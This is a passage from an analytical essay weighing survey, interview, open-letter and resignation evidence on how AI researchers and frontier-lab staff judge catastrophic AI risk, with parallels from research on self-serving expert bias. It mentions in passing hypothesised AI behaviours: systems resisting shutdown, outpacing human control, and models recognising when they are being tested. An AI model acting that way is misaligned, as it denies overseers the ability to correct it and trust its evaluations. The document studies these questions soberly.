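The correlation is modest and imprecise. It accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.40 to −0.05 if all 111 participants contributed. Fewer probably did, since the published shares for each type of career correspond exactly to 86 people (57 academics, 14 people in industry, 8 safety researchers and 7 others). With 86 people, the interval is about −0.42 to −0.02.

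A more serious problem is that those eight safety researchers could have produced the whole correlation. People who work on AI safety know its vocabulary and rarely think the risk is overstated, so adding a few of them to a sample creates a correlation between familiarity and scepticism even if the two are unrelated among academics, among industry staff and among safety researchers.

The size of this effect depends on four things: the group's share of the sample, how far it differs from everyone else in belief, how far it differs in familiarity, and how widely the answers vary overall. With no link inside any group, the correlation has this size:

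share × (1 − share) × gap in belief × gap in familiarity ÷ (spread of belief × spread of familiarity)

The safety researchers made up 9.3% of the sample. Their average on the "overstated" statement was 1.57, and the overall average of 3.13 implies about 3.29 for everyone else, a gap of 1.72. The spread of answers to that statement, measured as a standard deviation, was 1.19. The other two figures are assumptions. Suppose safety researchers averaged 3.3 on the familiarity scale and everyone else averaged 1.0, a gap of 2.3, and that the overall spread of familiarity was 1.2. The result is

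0.093 × 0.907 × 1.72 × 2.3 ÷ (1.19 × 1.2) ≈ 0.23,

with a minus sign, because the safety researchers were higher on familiarity and lower on scepticism. This matches the published correlation.

The result depends somewhat on the assumptions. The published shares for instrumental convergence are compatible with any spread from about 0.8 to 1.6. The safety researchers alone would produce a correlation of about −0.18 with a spread of 1.6, or −0.15 with a spread of 1.2 and a familiarity gap of only 1.5 points. So the safety researchers could plausibly account for most or all of the correlation, but the calculation doesn't prove that they did.

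In the same paper, 15% of participants who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well agreed that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest. In a sample of 86, that is about 3 of 20 people compared with 27 of 66. The safety researchers' averages are consistent with seven respondents, in which case their average of 1.29 on this statement means that none of them agreed. If all seven were among the 20 who knew the term, leaving them out would raise the share who agreed to 3 of 13, or 23%, and shrink the gap from 26 points to about 18. A gap of that size could easily arise by chance with only 13 people on one side.

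Anyone with the individual answers could test this by recalculating the correlation without the safety researchers, then separately among academics and industry staff. The safety researchers would probably be the explanation if the correlation fell close to zero without them, but not if it stayed near −0.23. Even a result close to zero could hide a weak link, because with 78 people left, the 95% interval would extend about 0.22 either side of zero.

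Many participants evidently accepted much of the idea behind instrumental convergence without knowing the term well. Only 21% knew the term well or fairly well, yet 51% agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what it means. Academics came within 0.4 points of safety researchers on this statement but were 1.7 points more inclined to call the risks overstated. The two groups must have differed on something else, perhaps on whether people could switch such a system off or on how soon it might exist.

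Field found that the most concerned participants were slightly less familiar with machine-learning concepts. A sceptic could use this to argue the opposite, that concern comes from not knowing how the technology works. Both patterns could simply reflect what safety researchers study.

### Putting the arguments to researchers

A better way to test whether unfamiliarity causes scepticism is to show people the arguments and see whether their views change. Field's survey included a small experiment of this kind. Participants rated the nine statements, read one of four texts assigned at random, and rated the statements again. Three of the texts were warnings:

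- an excerpt by Stuart Russell on why advanced AI might not do what people want
- Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which mostly concerns other technologies
- part of *Situational Awareness*, in which Leopold Aschenbrenner describes a dramatic near future

The fourth was a WIRED article about blocking malicious uses of AI, which mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk and served as a comparison.

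Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the change was not statistically significant. Contrasting texts produced similar reactions. Participants rated Russell's excerpt the most plausible and convincing. Field suggests that people hold coherent worldviews and may be defensive about them.

The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text. Assuming individual changes had a spread of 0.8 points, groups of that size could reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 points or more between two texts. The reading also took less than five minutes, which is too little time to learn a field.

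Some participants rejected what they read for specific reasons. One objected to extrapolating from a graph, arguing that trends don't reliably predict the future. Another wrote that there was "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Their disagreement is hard to attribute to unfamiliarity alone, since they had just read an argument for concern.

An earlier pilot study, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, suggests that a text's style affects how researchers receive it. In the study, 28 machine-learning researchers rated how much they liked various readings, how far they agreed with them and how informative they found them. They preferred technical texts written for people in their own field, usually by other machine-learning researchers. They often criticised texts for being too philosophical or speculative and for lacking empirical evidence.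 The ratings don't measure whether the readings made anyone more concerned about the risk.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* found much larger changes. At Harvard in March 2026, 89 people answered the same questions before and after a talk and two-sided discussion about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of those who knew little about the topic, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, nobody raised it and 20% lowered it.

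This fits the idea that exposure changes the minds of newcomers, but it is weak evidence about AI researchers. The audience had chosen to attend, and no comparison group heard a different talk. Experts who already gave a very high probability had little room to raise it. Nate Soares, one of the study's two authors, also co-wrote the book.

### Vael Gates's interviews

In February and March 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Vael Gates made the most extensive attempt to put these arguments to AI researchers, interviewing 97 of them for 40 to 60 minutes each. Most had submitted papers to leading conferences. Gates later said that the invitation did not mention AI safety, which makes it less likely that worried people volunteered. But the response rate was very low, and the people who agreed tended to be friendly.

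In long conversations with AI researchers, Gates presented two arguments that highly intelligent systems would be dangerous and asked whether each seemed valid. The first was that such systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and the second was that they would have an incentive to avoid being shut off or limited. For each argument, 55 of the 97 researchers said at some point that it was valid. Another 40 never accepted the first, and 36 never accepted the second. Common objections were that people would oversee the systems and that designers would not give them goals that led to such behaviour.

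In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates looked for traits that correlated with accepting the arguments. Researchers who had already heard of AI safety were slightly more likely to accept them. For the argument about designers' intentions, the correlation was about 0.19, with a 95% interval from just below zero to 0.38. Only three of the 97 researchers already worked on alignment, too few to produce a correlation of that size. The result is therefore better evidence than Field's for a weak link between familiarity and agreement among researchers in general. It also fits AI Impacts' finding that researchers who had thought more about smarter-than-human machines gave extinction a higher probability.

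Almost everyone who accepted the arguments expected AGI to arrive eventually, and the pattern was similar among published researchers. Researchers at higher-ranked universities were also more likely to accept both arguments, with a correlation of 0.37 among 67 people. Those who accepted them had a higher average h-index, a measure of how much a researcher has published and how often others cite it. These results are evidence against the idea that concern is mainly found among weaker researchers. But Gates compared many traits without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some of the links probably arose by chance.

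Differences between subfields were less reliable. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where systems learn by trial and error, were more sympathetic to the arguments, while those in computer vision were less so. Gates called the subfield results chaotic and did not trust most of them. Academics and people in industry differed little.

Five to six months later, Gates contacted 86 of the researchers again, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to take some new action at work. None of those 12 had said during the interview that they were interested in working on alignment.

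A lasting effect did not necessarily mean greater concern. Researchers who hadn't accepted the argument about designers' intentions were more likely to report a lasting effect than those who had. The interviews also had no comparison group, and some people may have reported an effect to be polite to an interviewer they liked.

Gates's question about whether people had changed their minds during the interview has a similar problem. Of the 58 researchers with a recorded answer, 24 (41%) said yes, but Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have changed their minds. If everyone without a recorded answer would have said no, the share would be 25%. People who reported a change were much more likely to report a lasting effect months later (correlation 0.49), so their answers probably reflected more than politeness during the interview.

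The evidence suggests that people who know more about AI safety are slightly more concerned, even outside the safety field. It does not show that unfamiliarity is the main reason for scepticism, because people who are already worried may read more about the subject, and many sceptics keep their view after hearing the arguments. A convincing test would randomly assign researchers to either a substantial course on AI risk, with arguments from both sides, or a course on something else, and compare their views months later.

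### Twenty-five interviews about automated AI research

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports 25 interviews from August and September 2025 about one route to catastrophe. If AI systems could do the work of AI researchers, they might design better systems, which would design still better ones. The extreme case is an intelligence explosion, in which progress grows exponentially and no longer needs people.

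Seven of the 25 worked at frontier companies, which the study defined as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and another four had previously worked at one. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two were at nonprofits.

Twenty of the 25 experts identified automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Their main reason, given by 18, was that it would make other risks worse. Seventeen feared that AI would advance faster than people could understand or control it, and six worried that whoever automated research first could gain a lead that nobody else could close.

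The 80% share applies only to this group, and Field and colleagues make no claim about what AI researchers in general believe. They invited 182 people, and 25 agreed to take part. They found seven of the participants by searching for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops on related subjects, and ten through their own contacts or other participants' recommendations. They looked for people who disagreed, but most participants already had some connection to the subject.

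Academics doubted an intelligence explosion more than staff at frontier companies did. Most of the frontier staff saw a fairly clear path to automated research through gradual improvements, while academics more often expected major obstacles. One doctoral student doubted that current language models could produce ideas that change a field, partly because even experts can't reliably recognise such ideas in advance. All the frontier staff said their colleagues regularly discussed AI improving itself, but the doctoral student thought most AI researchers never considered the problem.

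The two camps differed less on risk than on speed. Of the 25 participants, 20 called automated research a severe and urgent risk. Only 16 of the participants were not academics, so at least four of the nine academics must have shared this view. Sixteen participants expressed doubts about explosive growth, so at least 11 must have had such doubts and still considered the risk severe. These views are compatible, because a researcher can think that progress will be too gradual for an explosion but too fast for governments to keep up.

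These results don't contradict Field's earlier survey, in which people in industry were no more concerned than academics. Field's survey, like the AI Impacts survey, did not separate frontier companies from other firms, and it asked about catastrophic risk in general.

### Why frontier staff and academics differ

*What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) lists three explanations participants gave for the split: closeness to progress, selection and hype. Each could be partly right.

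People at frontier companies may know something that outsiders don't. They use new models before the public does, and one participant said colleagues recalled objections from two and four years earlier that "just turned out to be false". Field also notes that models as capable as GPT-5 arrived earlier than researchers expected. If inside knowledge explains the split, academics should move towards the companies' view as they see the same results. But such knowledge is better evidence about how fast AI will improve than about whether people will keep control of it.

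Selection could produce the same split even if researchers learned nothing at frontier companies. Those who expect AI to transform the world have more reason to join the companies building it, and participants at those companies said that "deep believers" often come from academia. The study's recruitment could also have widened the gap, since earlier participants could recommend new ones.

Incentives may matter too. AI companies need investors, so they benefit when people believe their technology will soon be enormously powerful. Anonymity gave the interviewed staff less reason to promote their employer, but people can sincerely come to believe what benefits them. Commercial incentives less obviously explain why staff would call their own company's goal one of the most severe risks from AI, though warning that a product is dangerous also implies that it is powerful.

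Academics have incentives of their own. One professor said that scepticism is part of academic culture and that someone who doesn't criticise seems not to know enough. A doctoral student feared that academics who talk about an intelligence explosion could look like "a bit of a crackpot", and a frontier researcher thought they might lose funding. Academics may therefore hold back concerns they would express elsewhere, and company staff may similarly repeat claims they would drop if they left the company.

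One participant, a professor from China, said that Chinese AI companies focus on applications and that people there think an intelligence explosion is still years away. If so, working at an AI company doesn't by itself make someone expect an explosion. But this is one person's impression of other people's views, and it doesn't show whether those views come from culture or from distance to the frontier of AI development.

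The four former frontier researchers had seen the work from inside but no longer depended on the company. Their views on the path to automated research were mixed. This could be because they lost an incentive when they left, but it could also be because their knowledge was out of date or because sceptics were more likely to leave.

A study that followed the same researchers over time could separate the explanations. If selection is responsible, future company staff should hold different views from their academic colleagues before they join. If inside knowledge is responsible, their views should change after they join and mostly stay changed when they leave, at least until newer systems make that knowledge obsolete. A change that faded soon after they gave up their salary and shares would point to incentives.

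## Polls, open letters and resignations of technology workers

Nobody seems to have surveyed a representative sample of technology workers, founders or investors about catastrophic risk. The available evidence is one company's survey of its own staff on other subjects, and what individual employees have chosen to sign, post or give up. This evidence can show that some insiders are seriously worried, but it is a much weaker guide to how many are.

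### Why ordinary polls don't reach them

Pollsters can contact researchers through the email addresses on their published papers, but there is no comparable public list of technology workers. Employers know who their workers are, but have obvious reasons not to let outsiders ask them whether the company's product might cause deaths.

General opinion polls include too few technology workers to measure their views well. Park's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of research by Anthropic, describes a poll that 10,980 US adults answered in August 2026. If 20,000 of the country's roughly 270 million adults work on AI at the leading companies, a perfectly representative poll this size would include about one of them. If two million Americans write software, it would include about 80, and a result of 50% among those 80 would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

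An open online poll can attract far more technology workers, but mostly those who find the subject interesting. When Anthropic put a short quiz about AI and the economy on its website in September, 23,075 people from 146 countries took it within 48 hours. That is twice the size of the August poll, but it represents only the sort of people who visit such a page. Self-selected polls are still useful for finding out what reasons people give, and they can suggest which answers go together.

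The evidence on founders' and investors' attitudes consists mostly of statements by famous individuals such as Elon Musk. Journalists have much more reason to quote a striking number from a celebrity than to ask the founders of a thousand smaller companies.

### What Anthropic asked its staff

The largest published survey of staff at a frontier company is Anthropic's survey of its own employees. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares their expectations with those of the US public. The staff poll ran from 9 to 12 August and drew 1,334 responses from all departments. Morning Consult polled the public the same month through an opt-in online panel and weighted the answers to match the adult population.

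| Question | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of own working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% (those with jobs) | 75% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of own current work by 2030 | 5% (those with jobs) | Over half |
| A task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% (those who use AI at work) | 59% |
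| Median economic growth in 2030 implied by the answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

The last row comes from feeding each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model. An economy growing at 17.1% a year doubles in about four and a half years, while one growing at 5.4% takes about 13.

The difference between staff and the public is too large for nonresponse to explain easily. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees in November. It probably had fewer in August, so at least a quarter of them seem to have responded. If 27% did, the share of all staff expecting a Nobel-level discovery would fall to the public's 39% only if about 20% of nonrespondents expected one.

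The two polls also differed in their answer options. The public could answer "don't know", and between 12% and 21% did, depending on the question. The analysis excluded these people. Counting them would lower the public's 39% to between 31% and 34%. Staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option.

Staff and the public broadly agreed about what AI can already do. This counts against the idea that employees rate their industry's product more highly in every respect, since they should then have rated its present abilities more highly too. Park reports that the research team attributes the gap to different experience of AI. That explanation fits the answers about time saved better than the agreement about present abilities. Selection could also explain the gap, as it could the split between frontier staff and academics.

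The survey covered what AI will be able to do, how widely people will adopt it, how independently it will work, how much time it will save, and whether people who lose their jobs will find new ones. It did not cover catastrophic risk. The 91% is not a measure of concern, since the published researchers who thought AGI inevitable were also much keener on fast development.

Among both Anthropic's staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in each group. The two groups therefore seem to disagree much more about how capable AI will become than about what capable AI would do to jobs. If staff worry more than the public about catastrophe, the same comparison would show whether this is only because they expect more powerful systems or also because they see more danger in a system of any given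 power. Anthropic collected its staff's answers in four days, so adding a question about catastrophe would have taken little effort.

### Who signed Pacing the Frontier

*Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI research, bears more directly on attitudes toward catastrophic risk. Its signatories accept "a real risk" that AI development will outpace people's ability to understand or control it. The letter had 1,134 signatories on the day of publication, according to Stan (2026) in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. Its site later showed 1,171, and CNN's Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman reported nearly 1,400 in September in *‘Gambling with our lives’*.

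The total doesn't show how many signatures came from each company. The first 20 names on *Pacing the Frontier* divide as follows:

| Employer | Signatories | Roles |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 8 | Chief executive, four other co-founders, three other staff |
| OpenAI and its foundation | 4 | Chief scientist, chief research officer, the foundation's head of AI resilience, one other |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 4 | Chief strategy officer, vice president for AI safety and alignment, two research scientists |
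| Meta | 3 | Chief scientist of Meta AI, vice president for AI research, director of alignment and risk |
| Thinking Machines | 1 | Chief scientist |

These 20 signatories are mostly prominent people, so they are a poor guide to the other 1,151. But they show that support for the letter extended well beyond safety teams. Only three have safety, alignment or resilience in their job titles, and several direct the research that makes AI systems more powerful.

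Anthropic's founders were far more likely to sign than its staff as a whole. Five of the seven founders are among the first 20 names. Even if all 1,171 signatories had worked at Anthropic, they would have made up less than a quarter of its November headcount. The company was presumably smaller in July, but hardly small enough for the staff's signing rate to match the founders'.

The share of employees who sign an open letter can be much lower than the share who agree with it, because signers also have to hear about the letter and be willing to support it in public. For example, two companies might each have 2,000 employees, 60% of whom agree with a letter. If the organisers reach 80% of employees at the first company, and half of those who agree are willing to sign, the letter gets 480 signatures, or 24% of staff. If they reach 40% at the second, and only one in ten of those who agree will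 sign, it gets 48 signatures, or 2.4%. Staff at the first company would appear ten times as concerned, even though opinion is the same at both.

Willingness to sign probably did vary between employers. Stan reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the letter. An Anthropic employee who signed was publicly agreeing with the chief executive, which takes little courage and might help a career. Dividing signatures by total staff would also make AI researchers at Google and Meta look less concerned than they may be, because both companies employ many people in advertising, sales and other work far from advanced AI.

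The letter's request was so mild that a refusal to sign is as hard to interpret as a signature. Someone who gives catastrophe a 50% chance might refuse because the letter includes no request to slow down now. More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading in November, calling for a ban on AI systems that build more powerful AI. An employee who agreed with them might have thought the letter too weak to sign.

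Some signatories went further than the letter in their comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and wrote that survival requires coordination. Will Yager of Anthropic compared AI to splitting the atom, with immense benefits as well as risks. Stephanie Chan of Google mainly feared that AI would progress faster than societies and states could adapt.

Chan also wrote that the technology's progress had surprised her every few months, even though she kept revising her predictions. Her colleague Matthew Rahtz called the recent pace a shock, even after three years of evaluating AI capabilities. These remarks fit the idea that seeing progress up close raises concern. But only 76 signatories left comments, and those who weren't surprised by the pace would have had less reason to write about it.

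### The resignation and estimates of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, 27, announced his resignation on 8 September after three years of training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Much of the attention went to his claim that those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that many executives and senior researchers try to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

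Three safety researchers at Anthropic publicly supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, perhaps in the next few years. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Later that month, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave his own estimate of at least 10% in a video for Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit.

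Gold and colleagues misreported Hubinger's estimate as under 10%. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* quotes his post, which gives it as greater than 10%. The figure is his personal view, not a company forecast, and it concerns future systems. In a follow-up post, he noted that, according to Anthropic's risk report, present AI has little chance of gaining the power to do such harm.

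The statements differ in what they claim. Hubinger gave a deadline, while Reuters' account of Nanda's video mentions none. Marks and Coxon gave no probability, and someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% might agree that AI "could" kill everyone. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board the day after Coxon's post, made a conditional claim. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they built it without more robust alignment. This leaves open how likely he thinks they are to build it that way.

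Hubinger, Marks and Benton all work on safety, so their concern is unsurprising. Coxon's is more unusual because he worked on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its knowledge and ability. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still had equity in OpenAI. Giving up those shares is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, even if critics see such warnings as marketing.

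Coxon's resignation is weaker evidence that he knew something outsiders don't. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that the pressure to race would lead companies to do so later. He did say it was "just a daily fact" of the work that models recognise when people are testing them, but he was at Anthropic for only four months. His claim about what "the people building AI" believe presumably rests on the colleagues he talked to.

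### Whether senior staff worry more

Marks also claimed that "in general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are," which a survey could test. The names listed first on *Pacing the Frontier* fit this claim, but a list that puts prominent people first would start with senior names whether or not the claim is true. AI Impacts found little sign of this pattern among published researchers.

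Anthropic's history could produce this pattern even if promotion and experience had no effect on anyone's views. Nolan reports that most of the company's early employees came from the AI safety community. The company has since grown to thousands of people, and early employees have had more time to reach senior posts.

Suppose 80% of a company's first 500 employees are concerned, compared with 40% of the 4,500 who joined later. Suppose also that early employees hold 300 of the 500 senior posts, and that senior and junior staff who joined in the same period are equally likely to be concerned. Then 64% of senior staff are concerned, compared with 42% of everyone else, because a larger share of senior staff joined early. Comparing senior and junior staff who joined in the same year would help separate the effect of rank from the effect of when people joined.

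### Employees who stay silent or leave

Public statements are very weak evidence of how common concern is unless one also knows how likely a concerned employee is to speak out. Four people associated with Anthropic made headlines in the week of Coxon's resignation. If one in 100 concerned employees speaks publicly, about 400 people are concerned, or 8% of a staff of 5,000, but if only one in 1,000 does, the total is about 4,000, or 80%.

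Publicity makes the count of resignations even less reliable. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", his post got about a million views in two days. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg suggests that the public was already angry about data centres by September, and that a belief can spread partly because people keep seeing it repeated. A count of famous resignations would therefore reflect what the public was ready to hear as well as what employees thought.

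Some accounts suggest that employees are more worried than they admit publicly. Besides Coxon's remark about executives, Axios reports that its journalists spoke to dozens of people inside the companies over several months and found them increasingly "spooked". These accounts are useful evidence, but people tend to confide fears to someone who seems likely to sympathise, and calm employees have little reason to contact a reporter.

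Technology workers who stay silent may be hiding doubts about the risk as well as fears about it. At a company whose leaders warn of extinction, an engineer who thinks the danger is exaggerated may see no benefit in saying so. Elsewhere, workers may feel pressure not to voice concern. According to The Jerusalem Post, current and former OpenAI and DeepMind researchers said in Palisade's videos that the companies celebrated people who build new models more than people who urge caution. However, Palisade was collecting warnings, so its videos can't show how many of the researchers' colleagues would agree.

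Employment agreements usually forbid staff to reveal confidential information, and some exit agreements also forbid criticism of the company. An employee bound only by confidentiality can publish a probability of catastrophe but not the unreleased test result behind it. Axios calls the September warnings vague and impossible to validate. Their vagueness is weak evidence against them, because contracts might force someone with alarming inside knowledge to write much the same post as someone with none.

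Surveys and letters limited to current employees exclude people who have left. Geoffrey Irving worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind before co-founding the nonprofit Resolution, and he now argues that the companies should "just slow down". Rosie Campbell, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, left in 2024 after finding it harder to shape the technology's direction. Their departures may have made the remaining staff look less concerned, even if nobody who stayed changed their mind. If 300 of a company's 1,000 employees are concerned and 100 of them leave, the concerned share falls from 30% to 22%.

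Many people who leave over safety go on to build AI elsewhere. Former employees told Nolan that the seven founders of Anthropic left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and signed *Pacing the Frontier* two years later as an Anthropic employee. If the 100 people in the example joined a rival with 200 employees, half of them concerned, the concerned share there would rise from 50% to 67%. A survey of both companies would then find a wide gap in concern, much of it caused by people changing jobs.

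## How employers and money affect experts' risk judgments

Experts in older industries have tended to see less danger in their employers' products than others did, though the difference was often modest. The same tendency would be harder to detect in AI, because some people have a financial incentive to play down catastrophic risk and others have one to play it up. It is also hard to tell whether an employer changed people's minds or hired people who already agreed.

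### Experiments on self-serving judgment

Some of the clearest evidence that having a stake in a question can change someone's sincere judgment of it comes from an experiment with students negotiating over a lawsuit. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, gave pairs of business students a case in which a motorcyclist sues a car driver for $100,000 after an accident. One student was the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and both read the same 27 pages of evidence. They had 30 minutes to settle and paid legal fees for every five minutes of delay. If they failed, they had to accept the decision of a judge who had read the same material and awarded $30,560.

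Before negotiating, each student guessed what the judge had awarded. Close guesses earned money or marks, so students had no reason to exaggerate. Those playing the plaintiff still guessed $21,783 more on average than those playing the defendant. The researchers had assigned the roles at random and given both sides identical information, so neither prior opinions nor inside knowledge can explain the gap.

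The bias appeared even when little money was at stake. Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, describes an earlier version of the study in which $10,000 in the case was worth $1 to the students. Some students learned their role before they read the evidence, and others learned it afterwards. If people read evidence in a biased way, those who already know their role should find it harder to agree. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, conclude from this series of studies that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively.

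The size of the effect is uncertain. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the earlier experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*. Students who knew their role in advance again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller than in the original. The statistical analysis supported no effect more strongly than it supported the original effect, although the researchers considered the replication successful overall. They also found that the way participants weighed the legal arguments accounted for the whole difference in settlements.

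Professionals seem to have this bias too. Stark and Milyavsky, who study lawyers' judgment, note that lawyers and law students tend to become overconfident and self-serving about fairness when they represent a client. A lawyer's position is closer to an employee's, since the lawyer is arguing for someone else's interest. Babcock and colleagues think experience would cure the bias only if people repeatedly saw their predictions fail, and even then they might blame the judge. Experts on human extinction cannot get that feedback.

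Telling students about the bias did not help, because they expected only their opponents to have it. Asking them to list the weaknesses in their own case reduced the gap between plaintiffs' and defendants' guesses to $4,676 and the share of pairs who failed to settle from 35% to 4%.

### Toxicologists and animal tests

Toxicologists have to estimate harm to people from incomplete evidence, and many work for companies that make or sell chemicals. Nancy Kraus, Torbjörn Malmfors and Paul Slovic published a survey of American toxicologists in 1992. An abbreviated version, *Intuitive Toxicology* by Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, gives the sample as 170 members of the Society of Toxicology. Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues later repeated the main questions in surveys in Canada (*Intuitive Toxicology II*) and Britain (*Evaluating Chemical Risks*, 1996).

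All three asked whether we can be reasonably sure that a chemical will cause cancer in humans if there is evidence that it causes cancer in animals. The table shows the share who agreed.

| Survey | Responses | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (published 1992) | 170 | 22% | 48.9% | 52.7% |
| Canada (1993) | 150 | 42.1% | 58.3% | 56.4% |
| Britain (1994) | 312 | 29.7% | 39.3% | 35.2% |

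Industry toxicologists were the least likely to agree in every country, but the gap between them and academics shrank from 27 points in the first survey, in the United States, to 16 in Canada and then 10 in Britain. The Canadian and British gaps could each be due to chance. The 95% interval for the British gap runs from about −4 to 23 points, based on groups of roughly 118 and 84 people. Combining the three surveys, and assuming about 50 Americans in each group, gives a gap of about 16 points with an interval of 6 to 25. The link between employer and opinion is therefore probably real but weak, with a correlation of about 0.16.

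In Britain, industry toxicologists were more likely than academics to agree that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's (51.7% compared with 36.9%). When the statement specified that the animals had developed cancer, agreement was 22 points lower in industry and 2 points higher among academics. In Canada, it was 26 points lower in industry and 13 points lower among academics. We would expect this pattern if industry toxicologists' judgments were self-serving, since evidence of cancer counts against their employers' products.

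Experience, rather than financial interest, may explain part of this pattern. British government toxicologists, whose employer did not sell chemicals, were also 15 points less likely to agree with the statement about cancer. They and toxicologists in industry had more experience of assessing risks than academics did, which may have taught them to discount positive results. Among all the British respondents, 85.5% thought animal studies overestimate human cancer risk because some effects occur only at high doses.

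Selection probably matters too, since people who worry less about risks in general may be more willing to work in industry. The share who rated suntanning and alcohol as moderate or high risks was more than 15 percentage points higher among British academics than among industry toxicologists, though chemical companies have no obvious reason to defend suntanning. The different mix of men and women explains little of this gap. Women rated most risks higher and made up 38% of the academics but only 23% of the industry group. Even if women were 20 points more likely than men to call something risky, that would produce a gap of 3 points.

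Neil and colleagues call the American difference an "affiliation bias" and see it as a natural result of ambiguous science. The evidence was ambiguous. In the British survey, 312 toxicologists read the results of four animal studies of one chemical and judged how strong the evidence of cancer was in each. Only eight agreed with an official American panel on all four. Catastrophic risk from AI leaves at least as much room for interpretation, since nobody has observed such a catastrophe.

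### Nuclear waste and passive smoking

*Politics and scientific expertise* (1993), by Richard Barke and Hank Jenkins-Smith, found a similar pattern in a survey of 1,011 scientists and engineers about nuclear energy and its waste. Life scientists saw greater risks than physicists, chemists and engineers. Independently of field, scientists at universities and in state or local government saw greater risks than those who worked as business consultants, for federal organisations or in private research laboratories.

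The difference between levels of government arose even though neither was trying to make a profit. The federal government was responsible for finding a permanent site for the waste, while each state had reason to fear that the site would be on its territory. An employer's mission may therefore affect judgment, or attract people who share it, even without a commercial motive. But a statistically significant difference in a sample this large can be small. With two groups of 500, a gap of about 6 percentage points would be significant.

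Money seems to have mattered much more in research on passive smoking. In 1998, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero compared review articles on its health effects and found that those by authors with tobacco industry ties were far more likely to conclude that passive smoking was harmless. The quality of the reviews did not explain the difference. Reviewers summarise the same published research, so they had less reason than the toxicologists to reach different conclusions.

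Tobacco companies could have looked for scientists who already doubted the harm, so this doesn't prove that the money changed anyone's mind. But it does suggest that money may affect what experts publish for a sponsor more than what employees say in a survey. An employer gains little from a toxicologist's answer on a questionnaire, but it can use a favourable review in court. A confidential survey may likewise be a better guide to what AI companies' staff believe than the companies' public statements.

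### The certainty trough

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie proposed that confidence in a technology depends on how close a person is to the work. In his study of missile guidance, the people who produced the knowledge were well aware of its weaknesses. Those one step removed, who were committed to the programme but relied on other people's tests, were more certain. Outsiders who distrusted the programme or favoured a rival technology were also highly uncertain. MacKenzie called the dip in uncertainty among the committed users the certainty trough.

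If the idea holds for AI, executives, investors and enthusiastic customers should be more confident than the researchers who train and test the systems. O'Donovan and colleagues write that their survey supports this kind of pattern, with more uncertainty among the researchers closest to the technology, but their published results don't show it. Nearly everyone in the sample was a researcher, so there was no group of committed users to compare them with.

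Their comparison with the British public can test only the far side of the trough, the claim that outsiders are uncertain. Asked whether AI companies should be allowed to train models on publicly available text and images, 25% of the public and 5% of researchers answered "don't know". This fits the claim, but the question was about policy, not how well the technology works. The 2025 interviews about automated AI research fit the theory less well. Frontier company staff, who are about as close to the work as anyone, saw a clearer path to automation than academics did.

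A survey of chemical company managers offers an indirect test of whether being one step removed from the science makes people more confident. Mertz, Slovic and Purchase (1998), in *Judgments of Chemical Risks*, surveyed 19 senior managers at a large British chemical company. The managers saw less risk than British toxicologists as a whole, but their views were similar to those of toxicologists in industry and government. If being one step removed had made the managers much more confident, they should have differed from industry toxicologists too. However, a sample of 19 could easily miss a moderate difference, and people can see little risk without being certain about it.

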